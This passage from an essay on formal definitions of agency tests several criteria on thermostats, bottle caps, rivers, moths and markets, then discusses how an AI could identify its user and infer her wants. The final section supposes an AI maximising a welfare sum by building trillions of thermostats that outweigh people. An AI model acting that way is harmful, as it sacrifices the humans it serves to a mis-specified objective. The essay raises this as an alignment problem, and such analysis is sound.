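Filan admits that the bottle cap example is not very compelling against Yudkowsky, whose account also requires that positing an optimizer shorten the description of what happens. Describing the cap as "a rigid object of this shape" is shorter than any description of it as an optimizer. But Filan is uneasy about relying on this requirement, because he thinks a system that optimizes poorly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code, should still count as an optimizer.

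One reader proposed a weaker claim, that such objects are "downstream from an optimizer". The bottle cap would qualify because it raises a quantity its designers cared about. Filan replied that, under the proposed wording, the Earth's crust would also be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be fewer hotels without the crust. The adaptation test can separate the two cases. If bottles had wider necks, the designers would have made a wider cap, but no change in the benefits of hotels would have produced a different crust.

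*The ground of optimization* does not count a bottle cap as an optimizing system. With the cap on, the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the set of starting states. If someone moves a water molecule outside, nothing tends to bring it back. Flint compares the cap to a rock on a beach, whose molecules stay together without moving toward a target state.

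This answer works for a screw cap but not for a lid with a spring, which closes again from any angle. Because the lid moves from many positions into one and recovers from disturbances, the hinge, spring and lid form an optimizing system by Flint's definition, much like a ball in a valley. Flint can accept this as a very weak case, since his definition allows degrees of robustness. Another of Filan's readers made a similar point by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing equipment, which would keep the bottle closed against far more determined attempts to open it.

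Filan later found the opposite kind of counterexample. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts thought experiments that philosophers use to argue that someone can be responsible for an action even if she could not have done otherwise. It looks for a real optimizer whose absence would make no difference. One such case is a thermostat with an identical standby that takes over at once if the first fails, so the room stays at 20 degrees. Comparing the room with and without the first thermostat would show no effect on the temperature, even on days when that thermostat alone is controlling it.

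Filan instead wants a definition that someone could check by examining an algorithm before running it. In a later review of the bottle-cap post, he described agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works and said that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had yet produced such a definition. However, a definition can concern a system's internal states, as Biehl and Virgo's does, and still fail to exclude the cap. A cap is in effect a machine with one state and one output, so an observer can interpret it as solving a decision problem with a single option, just as they can interpret the jammed thermostat as wanting the heater on.

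### A river that always reaches the sea

The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares the set of states that lead to one destination to a drainage basin, where all surface water flows toward the lowest point. A river therefore fits Flint's definition almost by construction. Rain can fall anywhere in the basin, and someone can carry a bucket of water back upstream or roll a boulder into the channel, but the water still ends up in the sea. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring optimization". It explains that most definitions would include any system with an attractor, whereas people are usually interested in optimization because it is unusual, surprising or impressive.

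The results of the other tests depend on whether flowing downhill always leads to the sea. Suppose ten streams each reach a fork and take the lower side. If that side always leads to the sea, the record has a probability of 1/11 under both the rule "go lower" and the goal "reach the sea", and the Bayesian test gives a P(agent) of 0.5. But if the lower side leads into a lake with no outlet in three cases, the record has a probability of only 1/1,320 under the goal, and P(agent) is 0.008. The streams' MEG for reaching the sea drops from 0.69 to 0.08. Their MEG for reaching lower ground remains 0.69, so someone who chose that as the target would still conclude that the streams were fully goal-directed.

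The adaptation test should separate a river from a boat whose pilot wants to reach the sea. Suppose the river flows into the left channel of a fork, which leads to the sea, while the right channel leads to a closed lake. If engineers far downstream swapped the two channels' destinations, the water would keep going left because nothing changed at the fork, but a pilot who learned of the swap would go right.

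A dam just below the fork is a harder case. Water in the left channel backs up until it spills into the right one, so the river changes its route after a change in where the left channel leads. Kenton and colleagues' check for things that merely react to their surroundings would not remove this response, since the water backs up only because it went left. If the model's only variables are the route and the arrival at the sea, the procedure could therefore label the route a decision. Adding the water level at the fork as an ordinary variable solves the problem, because the river then follows one rule throughout, taking the side where the water can flow lower. Kenton and colleagues warn of this kind of false alarm, and any physical system that settles into a low-energy state seems likely to cause one if the model leaves out the forces acting on it.

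The river meets Kagan and colleagues' condition for agency, and the thermostat does not. With rainfall as its input and flow as its output, the river changes its own input-output rule, because the flow deepens the bed and the bed's shape determines how the next rainfall becomes flow. The condition is only meant to be necessary, so the river doesn't refute it, but the example shows how little the condition excludes, since a system can change its own rule without the change serving any purpose.

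### What evolution adapts to

Suppose a dark moth survives to breed with probability 0.6 on sooty trunks and 0.4 on clean ones, and a light moth the reverse. If the trunks turn sooty when 1 per cent of the moths are dark, the odds that a moth is dark grow by half each generation. After 23 generations, about 99 per cent of the moths are dark, although no individual moth has changed colour.

The moth population passes the adaptation test because its mix of colours shifts when a different colour gains a lasting survival advantage. If the birds disappeared, colour would no longer affect survival, and soot would no longer affect the mix. The procedure therefore labels colour a decision and survival its goal. But an experimenter who waited only one generation would see the share of dark moths rise from 1 to 1.5 per cent and might well conclude that nothing had happened. If the trunks alternated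 between sooty and clean each generation, the population would keep returning to the same mix and would never adapt.

MEG's unsigned score for survival, by contrast, falls and then recovers over the same period. Just after the soot arrives, the score is 0.64 because the population is reliably the wrong colour. It is almost zero after 11 generations, when the colours are nearly balanced, and back at 0.64 after 23. Because MEG describes the mix of colours at a given moment, the population appears to have no goal halfway through its adaptation. The Bayesian test has the same difficulty here as with the thermostat, since "the better hidden colour spreads" is as short a description as "the moths are trying to survive".

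An observer can easily attribute the wrong goal to evolution. Suppose greedy caterpillars always leave 1.5 times as many offspring as frugal ones in the same population. Each caterpillar leaves two surviving offspring when all are frugal, but only one when all are greedy, because greedy caterpillars strip the trees. The greedy type takes over as quickly as the dark moths did, and the average number of offspring halves. If an experimenter made the food shortage worse but kept the greedy type's advantage, that type would still take over, even if the population then died out. The population adapts to changes in which type reproduces more, but not to changes in how many moths there will be. Anyone who tested only with colours could easily have mistaken one goal for the other, because dark colouring on sooty trunks both helps a moth leave more offspring than its rivals and keeps the population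 larger.

The stricter definition of an optimizer requires an internal search guided by an explicit objective. Evolution may not qualify, because nothing in the population represents the number of surviving offspring. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* starts from that definition and urges much more care in using evolution as an analogy for developing artificial general intelligence.

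### What a market adapts to

Suppose people buy 100 − 10p loaves a day at a price of p pounds, and each loaf costs £2 to make. Competition drives the price down to £2, and the bakers sell 80 loaves. If more expensive flour raises the cost to £4 a loaf, the price rises to £4. Kenton and colleagues do not discuss this case, but they say that data about societies are likely to contain rules that depend on one another because agents are involved.

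Whether the market passes this test depends on why the bakers set their prices as they do. Bakers who pursue profit and bakers who habitually charge what a loaf costs would charge the same price on every ordinary day. They would differ if the price no longer affected anything and flour became more expensive. Profit-seeking bakers would then have no reason to change the price, so it counts as a decision. Bakers following the habit would still change it, so the procedure would not count it as one.

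A market's goal is also hard to identify from its ordinary behaviour. At £2, buyers gain £320 a day in total, which is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. Any other price would give buyers and bakers a smaller combined gain. With whole-pound prices from £2 to £10, the market therefore gets the highest possible MEG, 2.2, for maximising total gains, even though every baker cares only about profit.

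Suppose smoke from the ovens does £3 of damage to the neighbours for every loaf. Total gains, after subtracting the damage, are £80 at a price of £2 but £125 at £5. The price stays at £2 because neither bakers nor buyers pay for the damage, so the market's MEG for total gains falls to about 0.01.

The moth population and the market both contain smaller systems with their own goals. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* suggests describing markets and evolution as optimization at several nested levels. That fits the bakery, where a baker plans the day's loaves and competition determines which bakers stay in business. But the levels can conflict, as when greedy caterpillars flourish and the population shrinks. A goal found at one level may therefore be a poor guide to the goals at another.

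### The feature behind each split

Each disagreement has a fairly specific source, and in most cases a change to the data or the description would remove it.

| Disagreement | Feature that explains it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The thermostat's probability of being an agent is 0.98 or 0.50 | The hypothesis class | Agreeing in advance which goals and rules to allow |
| The thermostat has maximum MEG but fails the adaptation test | The data, since only one test varies the consequences | Testing it with the cooler, and using the signed score |
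| The cap scores 6.6 bits but is not an optimizing system | The alternative for comparison, an open bottle | Requiring recovery after a disturbance |
| The river is an optimizing system but fails the adaptation test | The object of the test, which is the outcome in one case and the policy in the other | Nothing, unless one side changes its definition |
| The moths adapt over 23 generations but hardly at all over one | The length of time that counts as a trial | Waiting until the colours settle |
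| The market seems to pursue total gains until the ovens smoke | The variables that the goal may mention | Including everyone whom the price affects |

The self-maintenance criterion would still conflict with the others after all these changes, because Barandiaran and colleagues mean something different by an agent. More data on the reversing thermostat would not show that it keeps itself in existence, and changing the variables would not make a moth's survival matter less to the moth. Barandiaran and colleagues did not set out to detect the thermostat's ability to cope with a new cooler.

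## Whether a far better predictor would call humans devices

The thermostat looked less like an agent once the device description included better rules, and the same could happen to people. Suppose a system counts as an agent because a goal predicts its behavior better than any direct rule the observer has. An observer with good enough rules for the human brain would not need goals to predict people, so the test of Orseau and colleagues would classify people as devices. The forum post *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* largely accepts this. It compares people to computer-controlled characters in a game, which seem less like agents the better a player can predict them.

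An observer can predict better by having more background knowledge, more detailed data or more computing power, and each affects the test differently. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) describes the ideal user of the physical stance as an imaginary being that knows all the laws of nature, knows the exact initial conditions and can compute any later state. Real observers get these advantages separately, for example from a neuroscience textbook, a brain scanner or a supercomputer.

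### Unlimited computation

The prior over all computable devices that Orseau and colleagues suggest, known as a universal prior, gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. They suggest the same kind of prior for goals. Anyone can then turn an agent description into a device description:

1. Take a goal u that takes ℓ(u) bits to write down. Its weight as a goal is 2^−ℓ(u).
2. Write a planner, a program that reads any goal and works out what a system pursuing it would do. Call its length c bits.
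3. Join the planner to the goal. The result is an input-output rule of c + ℓ(u) bits that makes the same predictions as the goal. Its weight as a device is 2^−c × 2^−ℓ(u).
4. Since this works for every goal, M_d is at least 2^−c × M_g.

The odds in favour of an agent, M_g / M_d, therefore cannot exceed 2^c. If the planner takes 3 bits, the odds never exceed 8 to 1, and P(agent) never exceeds 0.89, however long the record gets. The gridworld had no such cap because its device rules did not include a planner. With the cap, the odds of nearly 100,000 to 1 for the clumsy route to the blue balloon would require a planner of at least 17 bits.

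The value of c depends on the programming language. It could be 3 bits in a language with a built-in command for planning, but thousands of bits in one where planning has to be programmed. Even 1,000 bits would allow odds of up to 2^1,000 to 1, which is no limit in practice. The device rule also has to include a model of the surroundings, which the agent description does not. For human surroundings, that could make c enormous. So unlimited computation is not enough by itself to make people count as devices. It limits how confident an observer can be that they are agents, but the limit may be too high to matter.

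### Charging for running time

The universal prior doesn't depend on how long a program runs, but a speed prior gives slow programs less weight. In a simplified version, a program of length ℓ that runs for t steps has weight 2^−ℓ / t. The weight of the device made from a planner and a goal is then divided by a further factor of t, which raises the cap on the odds from 2^c to 2^c × t. With a 3-bit planner that runs for a million steps, the odds can reach 8 million to 1. An observer with limited computing power can therefore be much more confident that a system is an agent.

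Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. For example, suppose a machine follows a rule that takes 100 bits to write down and 2^20 steps, about a million, to run. Its weight as a device is 2^−120. If describing it instead as an agent that wants to do whatever the rule prescribes adds 5 bits, its weight as an agent is 2^−105, because planning steps don't lower an agent's weight. The odds are then about 33,000 to 1 that the machine is an agent.

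Doubling the penalty on the length of a goal, as they propose, reduces that weight to 2^−210, and the machine is a device again. But the change could make people devices too. A goal of ℓ bits now has a weight of 2^−2ℓ, while a device that joins a planner to the same goal has a weight of 2^−(ℓ + c) / t. The goal has the greater weight only if ℓ is less than c + log₂ t. With a 30-bit planner that runs for 2^40 steps, about a trillion, the goal has to be shorter than 70 bits. A simple goal might be that short, but a full description of what a person wants almost certainly would not be, and planning for a trillion times longer would add only 40 bits to the limit. If c included a model of human surroundings, the limit would be much higher. Whether people count as agents could then depend on whether their wants or their surroundings take longer to describe, which seems irrelevant to whether they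 are agents.

### A view of the neurons, or a copy of the weights

More detailed data is a greater threat to the agent description. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two snacks and picks the one they prefer 90 per cent of the time. An agent description with the right goal and error rate leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each choice. A device rule that predicts 99 per cent of choices correctly from the person's neural activity just beforehand leaves 0.08 bits. After 100 choices, the device description is ahead by 39 bits, which means odds of about 500 billion to 1 in its favour. Even if the neural rule took 1,000 more bits to write down than the goal, it would overtake the goal after about 2,600 choices.

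The device description comes out as more probable because mistakes are random in the agent model of Orseau and colleagues, whereas neural activity may help predict when a person will make one. But the most probable device rule could still include a goal, such as "choose the tastier snack, unless these neurons are quiet". The test classifies this rule as a device because its lapses aren't random. Orseau and colleagues also give a formula for the posterior probability of each device, so a user can at least check which rule is most probable.

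What is being tested also depends on whether the user lists neural activity as an input or an output. If it is an input, the system under test is whatever turns that activity into movement, which is mostly nerves and muscles, and it would not be surprising if the test classified that system as a device. If it is an output, the agent and device descriptions both have to predict it, and knowing that someone prefers chocolate barely helps predict which neurons will fire.

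Background knowledge shortens the description of some rules. For most people, the shortest description of AlphaGo's move-choosing network is its goal of winning at Go. But an engineer with a copy of the network can specify it in a few bits as "the network in this file" and run the copy to get the probability of every move. The engineer would classify the network as a device, while an opponent would classify it as an agent, and both would have applied the test correctly. Orseau and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that the prior could depend on the observer's background knowledge and computing limits.

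### Martians on Wall Street

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, replies to a version of the worry that he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. In it, Martians can predict everything people do from the motions of particles, without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians foresee exactly how his fingers will move and his vocal cords will vibrate. Dennett argues that they could still miss an objective fact, which is that countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

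He then imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. The human hears Mrs Gardner answer the telephone, repeat that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and ask the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating many details, such as how the car will slow down at a junction and avoid a collision. To a Martian with no concept of goals, the human's success would look like magic. An audience member in Oxford objected that a Martian who also simulated the human would have foreseen the human's prediction. Dennett grants this, but says the Martian would still be baffled that someone with so little information got it right.

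This is a good argument that goals pick out a real pattern. It doesn't show that the Martians' test would classify people as agents, because the Martians still predict better without referring to goals. They could also find the pattern by simulating a thousand ways of ordering the shares and noticing that the market always responds in the same way.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with Dennett's treatment of a lectern. He refuses to explain that a lectern will stay put by saying it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world, because this gives us no predictive power that we lacked. By that standard, human goals give the Martians nothing either. Dennett can count people as agents and exclude the lectern only if he compares predictions from goals with those from short rules that use the same limited information. "It stays where it is" predicts the lectern's behaviour as well as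 any goal does, but no equally short rule without goals predicts the arrival of the car, the boss and the wine from one side of a phone call.

The Martians can make that comparison too. If they apply the Bayesian test with a human observer's data, rules and computing budget, they will get the human observer's answer. P(agent) therefore depends on which observer's data, rules and computing budget are used, but not on who does the calculation. This fits Dennett's position that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

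### Predicting the result but not the moves

Demski's post *Vingean agency* starts from the opposite case, an observer who knows less than the system. The name refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than oneself. Bob, the observer, believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. If they play chess, he can't predict her moves, but he can predict that she will win. He has little need to track her beliefs separately from his own. If she wants cheese and turns left, he concludes that the cheese is probably on the left. Once Bob knows enough to predict everything Alice does, this kind of agency disappears.

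Bob couldn't apply the Bayesian test to Alice's chess, because the test requires him to calculate the best moves for her goal. He could instead measure her optimization power, which Demski suggests is arguably one way to formalise Vingean agency. If Bob assumes by default that a player in her position has an even chance of winning each game, and Alice wins 20 in a row, she scores 20 bits. An observer who could simulate both players and used that simulation as the default would give her zero bits.

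One reader doubted that this disappearance was a problem. Someone who could track every molecule in and around a helium balloon could predict that it will rise without using the concept of density, but that is no objection to the concept. Demski replied that entropy makes no sense without some notion of uncertainty. A theory of agency that assumes a perfect predictor may similarly lose its connection with optimization. The two points are compatible, because the reader's is a fair defence of human agency against the Martians and Demski's is about what a theory of agency has to include.

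Demski also suggests that agency might be Vingean agency from some perspective. Someone who knows exactly how ants find the food in a house can ignore the details and expect them to find it, which also saves effort. A far better predictor could likewise call people agents by taking a more limited observer's perspective. But the suggestion makes too many things agents unless it restricts which perspectives count. A child who knows that rivers reach the sea, but not that water takes the lower side of a fork, can predict a river's destination but not its route, so the river would count as an agent from the child's perspective.

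### Which tests the worry affects

The worry applies most directly to the Bayesian test, because a better device description lowers P(agent) even if the goal description predicts as well as before.

A better predictor affects the score of MacDermott and colleagues less, because its baseline is a uniform guess. Consider again the mouse that walks towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and suppose its neural activity shows in advance when it will go the wrong way. Its MEG for getting cheese is still 0.19, even if the user lists the neural activity among its inputs. The score rises to 0.69 only if goals may also be defined in terms of that activity, because "towards the cheese, unless these neurons are quiet" then fits every move. The uniform baseline also means that MEG cannot show when a simple rule would have predicted just as well.

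The adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues does not refer to an observer's ability to predict. They say it reliably classifies humans as agents, because it is easy to tell people that their actions have different consequences, and people usually change their behaviour when they learn this. Martians who ran the same experiments on the same variables would get the same result, but they might choose other variables. In a model made only of particles and unchanging physical laws, a person who learns something changes state, but no rule changes, so the test would find no adaptation. That result would come from the choice of variables, and a weak predictor could choose the same ones.

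Biehl and Virgo's consistency check doesn't compare predictions, so a rival description can't change its result for a given model of the system. The same is true of McGregor and colleagues' framework, though they consider the lack of a comparison between stances a crucial gap.

### Holding both descriptions

A predictor that can simulate a person's brain can also describe what that person wants. Dennett argues that any beings who observe, theorise and communicate have to see themselves as having beliefs and desires, so the Martians would at least have the concepts. He also notes that nobody can predict an alarm clock full of liquid helium from what it was designed to do. Similarly, when a person is exhausted or ill, a simulation should work better than reasoning from their goals. Knowing a person's goal is more useful to someone who has only overheard their phone call.

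For such a predictor, the label matters mainly if it leads someone to discard one of the descriptions. In the snack example, the person's preferences remain useful for prediction even though P(agent) after 100 choices is about one in 500 billion. Guessing by coin toss leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about each choice. Preferences remove 0.53 bits of it and the neural rule removes 0.92, so preferences alone provide 58 per cent of the neural rule's improvement over guessing, without a brain scanner. Reporting how much each description improves on chance, alongside the posterior, would show this.

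## What the disagreement means for an AI that must find humans in its world model

An observer can keep both descriptions of a person, but an AI that acts on people's behalf has to decide whom it is helping and what they want. Suppose Ada, who lives with a cat and a thermostat, switches on such an AI. It has learned a physical model of her flat, but no part of the model is labelled "Ada". To help her, the AI has to complete five steps, and the tests give conflicting results at each one.

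| Step | What the tests disagree about | A possible mistake in Ada's flat |
|---|---|---|
| Find candidate systems | Which variables to use, and how much detail | The model has air temperatures but no variable for Ada's decisions |
| Decide which are agents | The data, and what to compare a goal with | The thermostat counts as an agent |
| Draw their boundaries | Where inputs and outputs lie, and who shares a goal | Ada and the AI count as one agent, like the merged human and robot |
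| Select the humans | Whether self-maintenance matters | The AI serves the cat, or Ada's employer |
| Infer what they want | Which goals to consider | The AI mistakes a bad habit for a wish |

If the AI had a 90 per cent chance of getting each of the five steps right, independently, it would get all five right 59 per cent of the time. But real errors are not independent, and a later step can expose an earlier mistake. For example, if the AI drew one boundary around Ada and the cat, the pair's wants would probably make little sense.

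### Adding up the preferences of every structure

Oesterheld (2015) tries to avoid deciding which systems are agents in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*. Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. Economists had formalised it by assuming a list of agents with known utility functions. Oesterheld starts without such a list, from a cellular automaton (a world of cells that change by fixed rules, as in the Game of Life).

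In this proposal, a structure is any finite set of cells together with their values at one moment. A utility function u ranks whole histories of the world. Bayes' rule then gives

P(u given the structure) = P(structure given u) × P(u) / P(structure).

The first factor on the right is the probability that an approximately rational being who wanted to maximise u would have chosen this structure. P(u) is higher for simpler utility functions. Oesterheld concedes that no such being exists and that the structure has no hidden "true intentions".

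Ten cells can hold 1,024 patterns. In this example, indifference (a constant utility function) has a prior probability of 0.99 and some goal has a prior of 0.01. An indifferent being would choose every pattern equally often. If only four patterns serve the goal well, and the cells hold one of them, the goal's probability rises to 0.72. If half of all patterns serve it equally well, its probability rises to only 0.02. Under the formula, a pattern is therefore weak evidence for a goal that many other patterns would serve just as well.

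The welfare of a structure is the sum, over all utility functions u, of P(u given the structure) × u(h), where h is the actual history. Oesterheld adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step. This total includes stones and empty patches, but for them most of the probability should be on constant utility functions, which make no difference to decisions.

Including every structure also avoids drawing boundaries, but small agents could then outweigh large ones simply because more cells lie outside them. Suppose five cells in a patch of 25 form an agent, and adding any of the other 20 cells to the structure leaves the probability of the agent's goal unchanged. The sum then counts the agent about a million times, once for each of the 2²⁰ structures that contain it. It would count a fifteen-cell agent in the same patch only 1,024 times (2¹⁰), if we consider only structures that contain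 the whole agent.

Oesterheld similarly worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison of histories. This is hard to check because the formula is incomputable. The formula's total may also be infinite, though Oesterheld notes that we may still be able to compare two histories by adding up the differences between them.

### Searching for a single user

Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a proposal that does take the steps one by one. Kosoy first called it PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", and has since renamed it twice, most recently to Computational Superimitation. It is still informal, and she describes it as fairly speculative. The AI considers many hypotheses about the universe and does the following for each:

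1. Work out which computations the universe is running, and which of them are agents.
2. Find the user among the agents. If there is no user, or more than one, discard the hypothesis.
3. Infer the user's utility function.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, evaluating outcomes under each hypothesis by the utility function of that hypothesis's user. Kosoy suggests improving on this by letting the possible users bargain, with that policy as the fallback if they can't agree.

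Under one criterion, a computation is running if the world would look different had its output been different. This can give false positives when programs have linked outputs. For example, if one program searches for a proof and another for a counterexample, changing either output implies a change in the other, so both may seem to be running when only one is. A person should be easier to detect, because a brain carries out many other computations to reach each decision.

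In PreDCA, a system's competence at a goal u is

g = −log₂(share of randomly drawn policies that do at least as well for u).

The quantity g is Yudkowsky's optimization power, applied to policies instead of outcomes. The difference g − K(u) measures how much of an agent the system is, where K(u) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the goal u. Each extra bit of this difference doubles the probability that the system has that goal.

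Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to write down Ada's policy and 300 to write down the goal "stay healthy", and only one random policy in 2⁶⁰⁰ serves her health as well as hers does. That goal then scores 600 − 300 = 300. The contrived goal "do exactly what Ada does" takes about 1,000 bits. If policies are drawn uniformly from all sequences of a million yes-or-no choices, only one in 2¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ matches Ada's, and the contrived goal scores 999,000. If policies with shorter descriptions are more likely, the probability of drawing hers is about 2⁻¹˒⁰⁰⁰, and the contrived goal scores about zero. So the measure depends on a sensible prior over policies as well as over goals.

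The 2023 version also searches over an agent's possible beliefs. Kosoy interprets its score as roughly how many of the bits needed to describe a policy contribute to the policy's agency. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that some very capable agents could score low, because a program that searches for the best policy can be very short. Kosoy agrees and says that a realistic version would have to account for computing time.

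In the original version of PreDCA, the AI looked for its user among its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. Ada is a precursor because she could have left the switch alone. But the cat and distant aliens are precursors too, because the cat could have gnawed through the power cable and the aliens could have invaded long ago. The AI therefore also needed a rough model of human cognition to tell these precursors apart.

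The 2023 version relies more on the causal loop between the AI and its user. Ada can see everything the AI displays, and its camera records much of what she does. Kosoy expects no other agent to have such a short, tight loop with the AI in its early history. The AI considers only the policy Ada had before the AI began to influence her, so it gains nothing by changing what she wants.

Kosoy warns that the designers must set the threshold for agency correctly and make sure that nobody else is in the room, or risk an AI version of *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist's machine merges him with an insect. The cat could cause trouble even without a merger. If it reacts to the AI's voice, and the threshold is low enough to count it as an agent, the correct hypothesis about the flat contains two users, so the AI discards that hypothesis and cannot find Ada.

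### Whether only borderline cases are in dispute

According to one argument, the disagreement rarely matters because all serious tests count normal adults as agents, so an AI that serves adults can ignore disputes about thermostats. Kenton and colleagues, for example, say their method reliably classifies humans as agents.

The AI may not need a theory of agency to recognise people. Children learn to use the word "human" from examples, and a classifier trained on enough labelled pictures could distinguish a person from a cat. This is a strong argument that the AI could learn from examples how to apply the label in ordinary conditions.

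Some of the tests might not accept every adult. An adult who sometimes chose at random could fail Biehl and Virgo's definition, as the sticky thermostat did. Under the Bayesian test, a good enough predictor might classify people as devices. Flint's definition applies to a person together with their surroundings and doesn't single out the person. Kenton and colleagues remark that people can be almost perfect agents in some contexts and "manipulable like tools in others". But the adaptation test, MEG with a suitable goal, and the self-maintenance criterion should all accept Ada on an ordinary day. Even if we grant that the other tests could be repaired, the argument has more serious problems.

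### The same label with different boundaries and wants

Two tests can both classify Ada as an agent but place her boundary differently. Kosoy asks whether a person's outputs are muscle contractions or electrical activity at the edge of the brain or the cortex, and whether an inner monologue counts as an output. She hopes that combining her theories will settle this but doesn't know what the answer will look like for humans.

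Suppose a tremor makes Ada spill her tea on one attempt in five, at random. If her outputs are her movements, her MEG for drinking the tea is 0.19. If they are the signals from her brain, and she always intends to drink, it is 0.69. The inferred goal is the same, so the choice of boundary does no harm here. But if she spilled her tea every evening and never in the morning, treating her movements as the outputs would favour the goal "drink tea in the morning and spill it in the evening". The AI could repeat the inference with several reasonable boundaries and rely only on the wants it infers every time. That would protect Ada from this mistake but would leave some of her real wants undetected.

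Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raise a deeper objection. As Kosoy reports it, behaviour alone essentially cannot reveal a utility function, because for any policy, some utility function rewards following exactly that policy. Kosoy replies that such a function is too complicated to count. In the example above, her kind of complexity penalty removed the goal "do exactly what Ada does".

The penalty is less effective against regular mistakes. Suppose Ada wants to stay healthy but always cancels her dental appointments out of fear. Adding "but avoid dentists" to her goal might take 10 bits and raise g from 600 to 615, because fewer random policies do as well at the amended goal. Her score rises from 300 to 305. The amended goal is then 32 times as probable as "stay healthy", so the AI would help her cancel.

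The AI could learn to use other evidence, as people do with one another every day. Ada may say that she regrets cancelling, or ask a friend to take her next time. But the AI would have to assume that her regret is better evidence of what she wants than her cancellations are. That assumption seems right for dental appointments and wrong for someone who has learned to apologise for harmless pleasures. A test of agency doesn't supply it, even if the test classifies every adult correctly.

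Even a perfectly rational agent's policy would not fully identify its goal. Kosoy conjectured that the policy of an ideal agent determines its utility function almost uniquely. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that a Go player's strategy would stay the same if a strange position that never arises were worth −1.01 instead of −1. This ambiguity is harmless as long as nobody reaches that position, but Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested fixes.

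Wentworth's "pointers problem" is about what people's wants refer to. Ada wants her daughter to be happy. Happiness is a concept in Ada's model of the world, but the AI's model may contain only her daughter's words, movements and brain activity. Kosoy discusses the related problem that people care about things they don't observe, such as how many people have malaria. Even a simple goal is open to interpretation. Rajcic and Søgaard ask, for example, whether someone who wants cheese gets what they want by acquiring the legal rights to it.

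Kosoy has a reasonable answer to the complaint that human wants are too vague to model. Astronomers can usefully talk about the sun's centre of mass even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. Similarly, if Ada's daughter is healthy, has friends and says she is happy, every sensible translation of "happy" gives the same result. The translations give different results in unusual cases, such as a drug that makes her cheerful but indifferent to her friends. An AI could notice the difference and ask Ada, provided it had kept more than one translation.

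### Infants, people with dementia, digital minds and firms

Many people are not normal adults, and the criteria can disagree about them. A newborn may keep crying in the same way after crying stops bringing food, and so fail the adaptation test, even though it meets the self-maintenance criterion when it feeds. A man with dementia may walk to the old bathroom every morning because he forgets that the builders moved it. He doesn't adapt over many mornings, but he goes the right way if someone tells him where it is just before he sets out. Whether he passes the adaptation test would therefore depend on how an experimenter informed him.

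Software that reproduced Ada's decisions exactly would get the same MEG as Ada in the same situations. The self-maintenance criterion might exclude the software, because people keep its computer running. Kosoy's proposal identifies agents by their computations, whatever material they run on, so the software could qualify as an agent.

A defender of the reassuring argument can reply that whom an AI should help is a separate question from who counts as an agent. An AI's designers could tell it to care about all humans, including infants and people with dementia, and to use a test of agency only as one source of evidence about what those humans want, much as parents and carers do. This seems right for humans, but it doesn't help with digital minds, for which there is no category comparable to "human". Oesterheld relies on goal-directed behaviour partly because alternatives such as life, sentience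 and personhood are very hard to define for physical systems in general.

Tests can also count too many systems as agents. The price-setting firm described by Kenton and colleagues counts as an agent, so an AI that served every agent would serve the firm as well as the people who own it and work for it. If the AI weighted agents by competence, it might give the firm more weight than any of those people.

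Selecting only humans, or a single user, excludes the firm, but the AI could still mistake the firm's goal for a goal of its staff. Suppose Ada spends her working week selling insurance that she considers a bad deal. Most of her recorded decisions fit "sell more insurance" better than anything she cares about. The AI would have to notice that she does this only while someone pays her, which again requires a model of people as well as a test of agency.

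### Whether different models would draw the same line

Learning "human" from examples would be more reassuring if different AI models tended to form the same concept. The studies from 2025 and 2026 described earlier give only indirect evidence about whether they do. The grids that Arghal and colleagues decoded show that a model can contain information people recognise, even when it is unclear whether the model relies on it. The task encodings that Sen Sharma and colleagues found came from a single model.

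Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a classifier that looks for goals inside one model might fail on another, because researchers train such classifiers on common examples of goal-directed systems and hope that they generalise. They also suggest that a strategy that differs only slightly from an optimal one in a model's parameters could be almost arbitrarily far from the goal in human terms. These are arguments rather than measurements, and neither Arghal and colleagues nor Sen Sharma and colleagues compared how different models represent people or agents.

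One useful test would be whether models trained on different data agree on how to classify unusual cases, such as a sleepwalker, a patient under anaesthetic or a software copy of a person. Agreement on photographs of adults would be weak evidence, because models trained on human writing and pictures could have picked up the same common usage. Agreement between a language model and a model trained only on physical measurements would be stronger evidence.

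Kosoy conjectures that two agents of a certain kind in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar assumptions and share most of their evidence. She has not proved this, and it is unclear whether humans are agents of the right kind. Even if the conjecture is true, two AIs could agree about every computation in Ada's brain and still disagree about whether the notebook she relies on is part of her.

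### Optimizing towards the disagreement

Small differences between criteria matter more when an AI can reshape the world. Suppose two criteria both give each of eight billion people a weight of 1, but one gives a thermostat a weight of 0 and the other gives it 0.001. A billion thermostats would add only about 0.01 per cent to the second criterion's total. But an AI that maximised that total could build ten trillion tiny thermostats and keep every one at its target temperature, and together they would outweigh all the people. Oesterheld's sum seems open to this danger, since it includes every structure that ever comes into existence.

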